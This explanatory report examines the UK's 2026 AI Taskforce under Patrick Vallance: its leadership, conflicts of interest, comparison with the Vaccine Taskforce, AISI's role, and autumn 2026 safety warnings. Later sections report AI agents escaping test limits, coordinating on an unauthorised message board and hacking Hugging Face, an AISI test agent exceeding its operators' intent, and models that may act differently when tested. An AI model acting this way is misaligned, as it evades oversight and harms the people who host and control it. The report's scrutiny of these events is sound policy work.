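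In 2023 the government announced that Ian Hogarth, the technology investor it chose to chair an earlier AI taskforce, had agreed to steps that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built large AI models or safety tools for them. It does not appear to have published a similar statement about Vallance. He may have no conflicts of interest that need one, but the public cannot check whether he does.

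A dispute in September showed why this matters. Matt Clifford, who had helped Vallance with his 2023 review, was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) when he took a global lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic. Officials learned of his plan on 31 July and agreed restrictions with him in August. After the news became public, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Clifford resigned two days later but was to stay until November while the government looked for a successor.

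Chris McDonald MP, the science minister, told the committee that Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could particularly benefit Anthropic, and that ARIA should agree no partnerships with the company while he remained chair. These restrictions were quite strict, but McDonald did not set them out until mid-September, after MPs had asked. The Taskforce will advise on which AI tools the public sector should use, so its chair's interests are at least as relevant as those of ARIA's chair.

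### How closely it follows its models

*Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) reports that Narayan promised to apply the "urgency and importance" of the Vaccine Taskforce to AI. Vallance told a House of Commons committee in 2023 that he was proud of the Vaccine Taskforce's ability "to pull together industry, academia and Government". The new Taskforce could do the same for AI, but the Vaccine Taskforce also had a clear task and a great deal of money.

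Sunak's government had already tried to copy the Vaccine Taskforce for AI. In June 2023 it made Hogarth chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In the official announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce.

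| Condition | Vaccine Taskforce (2020) | Foundation Model Taskforce (2023) | AI Taskforce (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | A vaccine for priority groups by the end of 2020 | No numerical target, but safety research before a summit later that year | None published |
| Budget | £5.2 billion | £100 million to begin with | None published |
| Power to buy | Negotiated contracts that four ministers approved | "Delegated authority", with no details in the announcement | None published |
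| Specialist staff | The equivalent of 202 full-time staff, 80 of them from outside the civil service | Experts from government, industry and universities | Some senior AI specialists; total unknown |
| End date | Six-month term for the chair; unit closed in 2022 | None announced; became a permanent institute | None published |

The most serious difference is that the AI Taskforce has no measurable goal. Everyone could tell whether the UK had a vaccine by Christmas 2020, but people can argue for years about whether AI has transformed public services. The Taskforce could count how many officials have an AI tool, but this would not show whether the public was getting better service. A more useful target for DWP would be to cut the time people wait for a decision without making more mistakes. The department could test whether the tool helps by giving it to some offices before others and comparing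 the results.

The AI Taskforce should have several targets if, as ministers could argue, AI has too many uses for a single one. The Vaccine Taskforce's weaker record on its less measurable goals partly supports their argument.

The government has a better case on money. The Vaccine Taskforce had to pay companies to finish products that might not work, and no department would have done that alone. Many AI tools are already on sale, and departments have their own technology budgets. But a department that adopts a new tool also has to train staff and often replace old computer systems. It may put this off when money is short, and a Taskforce with no fund of its own could only offer advice.

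With the power to buy AI centrally, the Taskforce could probably get a lower price by negotiating for every department at once, as Bingham's team did for vaccines. But one large contract could leave the whole government dependent on a single supplier. Bingham's team deliberately bought from several companies in case some failed.

The Taskforce has no announced end date, which is reasonable because departments will be adopting AI for many years and the Vaccine Taskforce lost much of its expertise when it closed. Still, a date for a public review would force ministers to decide whether the unit was working. If Vallance's own post is a direct ministerial appointment, it would normally end by January 2028 unless the government extends it.

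#### How the 2023 taskforce became AISI

Ministers initially wanted the Foundation Model Taskforce to research AI safety, build British expertise in large models and help the country benefit from them. Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The leading AI companies promised to give his team early or priority access to their models.

The team soon focused on safety. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. At the international summit at Bletchley Park that November, it became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. Starmer's government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. When Ilott was promoted that summer, a former head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ replaced him as director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

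This is an encouraging precedent for the new Taskforce in some ways, because a small unit at the centre of government hired experts, got access to the companies' models and lasted through a change of government. Narayan called AISI the first body of its kind in the world.

But the 2023 taskforce had £100 million from the start, and the summit gave it a deadline. Its job was also easier, because it needed only a handful of companies to cooperate so it could test their models. The new Taskforce needs dozens of public bodies to change how they work, and many of them have more urgent problems. AISI's success is good evidence that government can build a team of AI experts quickly, but only weak evidence that such a team can change the rest of the public sector.

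### Objections to the design

#### Unclear leadership

Dods Political Intelligence warned that Vallance, Narayan and Romeo could compete for influence unless the government made clear who controls the Taskforce's budget, staff and final decisions. It also accepted that the arrangement could combine the strengths of a minister, an expert and the civil service.

The Vaccine Taskforce shows that shared leadership can work, but there it was clear who had to agree to a contract. Nobody outside government knows who has to agree to the AI Taskforce's decisions. Dunlop thought Burnham would need to demand clearer responsibilities for the new structure to last.

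The hardest case would be a disagreement between Vallance and Narayan. Narayan leads the Taskforce, but Vallance can go straight to Burnham, who would then have to choose between his minister and the adviser he appointed to help. One such dispute a year would not matter much, but if they happened often, officials would learn to wait for the Prime Minister's view before doing anything.

#### A chair without a department

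The chair has no departmental budget or staff to protect, so he can tell the Prime Minister that a favoured project is failing or that two departments are duplicating each other's work. His direct access to the Prime Minister may also give him influence with officials, as Bingham's probably did.

In exchange for that access, Vallance has given up the GCSA's staff and a minister's power to decide. His advice as chair can stay private, unlike most of SAGE's, and he cannot make the government follow it. His influence depends mostly on Burnham's continued interest, which could fade when a more urgent crisis arises.

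#### Safety testing next to promotion

AISI and the Taskforce are separate bodies in the same office, and Narayan is responsible for both. Critics can reasonably worry that officials who want departments to use more AI will not welcome bad news about it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split the work between two agencies in the 1970s. The comparison is imperfect because AISI tests models but does not regulate them.

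The overlap also predates the Taskforce. Narayan's junior post at DSIT, listed as *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, already covered both AISI and the government's plans to promote AI, as did Ilott's job there. The move to the OPMC brought AISI closer to a Prime Minister who has said he wants AI "to power a new industrial revolution". Leung is now both AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

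The government argues that AISI's findings are more useful when they reach decision-makers. A team that tests frontier models can warn the Prime Minister directly and advise the Taskforce before a department buys a risky product. Computer Weekly reported that when Tarassenko asked in July for reassurance that AISI would not lose momentum, Baroness Anderson cited Narayan's place at Cabinet. Narayan has since promised that the government will invest in controlling AI "in parallel" with its investment in using it.

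There is some early evidence that AISI can still publish embarrassing findings. In the summer of 2026 an AI agent in one of its own tests did things its operators had not intended. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and Narayan told Parliament about the incident in September. But this was a failure in AISI's own testing, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting similar incidents. AISI would find it harder to publish a serious flaw in a product the Taskforce was urging departments to use, because Narayan would be the minister responsible for both the warning and the rollout.

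## The Taskforce from August to December 2026

In its first four months the Taskforce filled two senior posts, but the government does not appear to have announced any programme, purchase or report in its name. In July ministers had talked mostly about using AI to improve the economy and public services, but by the end of November Burnham was warning that people could lose control of the technology. He gave most of the resulting safety work to AISI and a new Cabinet committee.

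### New staff and a quiet chair

Ilott's appointment became public in August, and on 23 September the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's move to security adviser. She gave up her full-time jobs with the Prime Minister and AISI because of "personal circumstances" and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

Leung had a leading role in setting up AISI and building its research team. Narayan also credited her with an AI agreement between the UK and Ukraine and with establishing the AI Growth Zones. Her experience of testing models should help a unit that encourages departments to use them. But the Prime Minister lost a full-time adviser, and the Cabinet Office promised a successor only "in due course".

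Vallance has attracted little press coverage as chair. When journalists quoted him, as Markson did, they used the remark he made on his appointment about the government's commitment to AI and science. He may have spoken at events or in the Lords without being reported, and a chair who advises the Prime Minister does much of his work in private. Still, no public evidence supports crediting him with what other people announced that autumn.

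Neither Vallance nor Ilott appeared at a long parliamentary hearing on AI on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three witnesses from government: Henry de Zoete, AISI's director; Cat Little, from the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, who built the first Vaccine Taskforce team and is now a director general at DBIST. The hearing was mainly about safety, which is AISI's field, and the MPs may not have invited Vallance or Ilott. But the inquiry also covers AI adoption, which is the Taskforce's job.

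Four months is a short time for a new unit, especially when many of the officials it works with had just changed departments. The Vaccine Taskforce reached its agreement with AstraZeneca within two weeks of its launch, but Vallance had already been preparing for months. Independent experts, including those at the Institute for Government, have so far had little to assess except the AI Taskforce's design.

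### The case for "leverage"

The government had not published a goal for the Taskforce, so outsiders proposed one. Callum Coleman, who works in public affairs at the University of Oxford, and Ed Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser, wrote *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. They argue that the mission should be "leverage", meaning having things that the United States and its AI companies need. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, hosted the essay but did not necessarily endorse it.

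Coleman and Lawrence start from Britain's dependence on foreign AI. In June 2026 President Trump placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and British users lost access for three weeks. AISI lost access too, although it had been one of the few organisations to test Mythos before its release. Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to keep using American AI, because they think countries that use it well will gain a large advantage. They also want Britain to be too useful to cut off, and able to cope if it is cut off anyway. Their target is guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this Parliament.

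The Taskforce would pursue this in several ways:

- **Data centres.** Britain would offer American companies good terms for building here, and they would guarantee access to their models in return.
- **A domestic fallback.** The government would secure enough computing power under British control to keep critical services running if foreign models became unavailable. Public systems would be able to switch to openly available models.
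- **Verification.** British companies would develop technology to check whether a country was secretly training new models or hiding chips. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow down AI, each would need this to trust the other.

Coleman and Lawrence also want the Taskforce to have its own budget and the power to direct departments that hold up progress. Their main example is electricity. They cite an estimate from researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. They think Vallance could push through reform tactfully because they have seen him coordinate departments on the Oxford-Cambridge corridor.

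Their account of Britain's dependence is persuasive, and others had similar worries. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, called for an AI sovereignty plan. It warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming merely a valuable customer for other countries' AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

The proposed deal over data centres is weaker. In June the US government overrode Anthropic's wish to sell its product, and a similar order would also override a contract with Britain. Coleman and Lawrence reply that companies with expensive data centres in Britain would lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. Lobbying might shorten another interruption, but it could not guarantee access. A domestic fallback would be more reliable because it would not need anyone else's permission, though it would probably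 use less capable models.

The power to direct departments would be hard to arrange. Coleman and Lawrence say the Vaccine Taskforce had "sweeping powers", but it relied on money and quick approvals and could not order departments to act. Vallance is no longer a minister, so any power of direction would probably have to go to Narayan or Burnham. Other ministers would then have to defend in Parliament decisions that the Taskforce had forced on them.

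The essay also gives low priority to much of what the government asked the Taskforce to do. Coleman and Lawrence accept that the Taskforce should spend some time on AI in the civil service, but say it will have failed if that is all it achieves. They are right that access comes first, since departments cannot use models they cannot get. But a department with access may still use AI badly or not at all, and most of their proposals would not change that.

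### The autumn's warnings

In July several of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On 4 September Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan on behalf of the House of Commons science committee to ask whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough.

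Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, said in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, though it had also acted on some risks, especially to national security. The committee also found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. The Taskforce does not fill that gap, because it directs government strategy but is not a regulator.

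The committee also objected that large AI developers could pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their products. Departments that follow the Taskforce's advice become users of such products, so they could end up paying for harm caused by a fault that only the developer could have found.

Narayan still thought Westminster was too gloomy about AI. On 1 October he said the government should find a middle ground between "boomerism" (excessive optimism about AI) and "doomerism" (the belief that it will end in disaster), according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

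Eleven days later, at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) put much more weight on the risks. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also said the government took the recent warnings from AI companies and their employees "extremely seriously". He may not have changed his mind, since a minister can think predictions of disaster are exaggerated and still want to prepare for one.

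Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created its factory inspectorate. Earlier laws had done little for children working in mills because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were far too few for thousands of mills, but they established the principle that government should protect people from the harms of new technology. Narayan concluded that laws need expert institutions to support them, and he pointed to AISI's more than 100 technical experts.

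Unlike the factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter a mill, AISI depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models. Narayan had experts in place but no law to give them access, the reverse of the problem in 1833. Two weeks before the speech, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

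On the afternoon of the speech, AISI was due to publish its first view of where technical standards needed to improve. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI's guidance covered gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. Even without new laws, standards can help by giving companies and governments a common way to judge whether a test was good enough, though companies can still choose not to follow them.

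### The report from Byrne's committee

The committee that scrutinises DBIST, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, opened an inquiry with the 13 October hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and the MPs then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Afterwards Byrne said AI companies should not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

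The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The MPs wanted Britain to use more AI, citing estimates that it could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output. They argued that people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. Better safety would therefore help the Taskforce with its main job.

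They praised AISI but found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee three things:

- access to a new model before its release
- disclosure when something goes wrong
- action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety

The third is the hardest case, and Vallance's views on regulation had left it open in 2023. The MPs called for legal powers over access to models and for a way to restrict or stop a release. They also wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

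British law could do only part of this. The MPs noted that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. They were especially concerned about "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copies, so a ban on its sale in Britain would not remove those copies.

Chinese companies release many of these models, which also complicates Coleman and Lawrence's fallback. If Washington cut off American AI and a British department switched to an open-weight model, the best one available might be Chinese. The department would control its own copy but would still need to check that it was safe and had no hidden flaws.

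The committee thought the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Ministers may find that as hard as they did in March 2020, when Vallance said nobody would tell the scientists how many infections or deaths were acceptable. Without that decision, AISI can report what a model can do but not whether it is too dangerous to release.

### AISI's letter

On 29 November AISI's leaders, including its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent the Prime Minister a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They could not say how far it would go, or whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without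 human involvement.

The process would work as a loop:

1. A company uses its current model to write code, plan experiments and analyse results for the next one.
2. The next model does this work better and needs less help from people.
3. That model produces its own successor sooner, and the cycle repeats until people no longer contribute.

AISI's evidence concerned the early part of this process, when AI speeds up work that people still direct. The danger comes from the shrinking time between models. If the first new model takes 12 months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, model *n* takes 12 × 0.75^(*n*−1) months.

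| New model | Months to develop |
|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 9.0 |
| 3rd | 6.8 |
| 4th | 5.1 |
| 5th | 3.8 |

If outside experts need four months to test each model, they can keep up with the first four. Just over three years after the start, the fifth model would be ready before they had finished testing the fourth. The numbers are invented, and progress could be slower because experiments need chips and electricity, which a company cannot acquire as quickly as it can write code, and because new ideas may become harder to find. The testers could also use AI to work faster, but a more capable model could take longer to test, especially if it can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

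De Zoete and Burnikell thought that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain. They also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (Self 2026, in *Burnham*). The techniques may still work, but if developers cannot show this in advance, the public bears the risk that they will fail.

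AISI has an interest in warning of severe danger, since such warnings strengthen its case for money and for access to models. It has also tested more frontier models than most organisations outside the AI companies, and its directors were open about their uncertainty. Their most useful point for ministers was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it has begun, so a government that waits for proof may have no time left to write rules.

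### The attack on the benefits system

On 30 November, Burnham spoke to MPs about a recent cyber-attack on DWP, the benefits department. He said that investigations were continuing, but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools.

He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, and reports depend on what victims notice. Organisations may have become more likely to suspect AI after a month of news about it. Attacks probably did increase, since better models make them easier, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

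In response, the Prime Minister's Office announced that DWP would conduct an expert-led review to find lessons for other departments, and that the Cabinet Secretary would commission a quick review of cyber defences across government. Ministers also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, sets stricter rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, including a requirement to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It did not clearly cover government services. After an attack on a department, ministers planned a cautious amendment that would commit them only to reviewing whether the bill should cover those services.

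The attack also makes the Taskforce's work harder. Officials will be more careful about connecting new software to claimants' records, and they should be, since every connection gives attackers another possible way in. But departments will also need AI to find weaknesses in their systems before criminals do. The Taskforce could reasonably put defensive tools first, although it has not published any commitment to do so.

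### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Burnham set out his response at the Commons Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the Prime Minister. He told them the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", beyond which AI might improve itself in ways people could not understand or control. He had spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

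Vallance proposed four "guardrails" as a basis for international agreement. Byrne told him they echoed many of the principles in the report by Byrne's committee. The table matches each guardrail with gaps the committee had found in British rules.

| Guardrail | Related gaps in the UK |
|---|---|
| People control AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in | Too few controls on models that companies use internally before release; no power to halt a release |
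| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | No general duty to report incidents; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent experts check that developers are managing the risks | No legal right to test models; no independent check of safety claims |
| AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Weak safeguards for models that developers cannot recall |

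In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. They would help monitor the companies' internal use of AI, which outsiders cannot see and where recursive self-improvement would begin. But the experts would need protection from company management, and someone outside the companies would need the power to act on their warnings.

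Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. Their support is encouraging, but a company that fears its rivals will cut corners may want common rules and still object to publishing its own results.

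The government aims to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20, a group of large economies, includes both the United States and China, so it is a good place to seek an agreement that covers the main developers. But agreement is hard to reach because the G20 usually works by consensus, and it cannot enforce what its members agree. Burnham said that Britain did not have "a monopoly on the wisdom" and described the guardrails as the start of a conversation.

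Downing Street's announcement did not include a law on frontier AI. It cited the £500 million in the October Budget, which came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. These sums are large compared with AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year, but the announcement did not specify how the government would divide the money or how many years it would cover.

### Who has to do what

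Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while ...". Downing Street did not name the Taskforce or Vallance in its account of the plans. The table divides the work according to that account and the Taskforce's remit from July.

| Task | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami | AISI |
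| Offer independent testing to AI companies, and expertise to other countries | AISI |
| Settle government policy on AI's opportunities and risks | AI Cabinet committee |
| Seek agreement on the Manchester Compact | Burnham, through the G20 presidency |
| Draw lessons from the attack on DWP | DWP, with outside experts |
| Review every department's cyber defences | Romeo, as Cabinet Secretary |
| Direct the AI strategy and get public bodies to use AI | The Taskforce |

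AISI gained the most work. It now has to help write international standards and advise foreign governments while continuing to test models. It has no new legal powers for this work. If companies withhold their models, its advice on standards will rest on older evidence.

The Cabinet committee overlaps more with the Taskforce, since both are supposed to direct AI policy across government. The simplest division would be for the committee's ministers to make decisions and for the Taskforce to prepare options and make sure departments carry out what is decided. That would partly make up for the fact that the Taskforce cannot overrule departments. A health secretary who opposed one of its plans would have to argue against it in front of the Prime Minister and would then be bound by the result.

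The committee could also reduce Vallance's influence. Cabinet committees consist of ministers, so he could attend only by invitation, and Narayan would normally speak for the Taskforce. Vallance could still speak directly to Burnham. But if the Prime Minister hears regularly from AISI about the risks and from a Cabinet committee about everything else, he will need a separate adviser less, unless Vallance can tell him something that they cannot.
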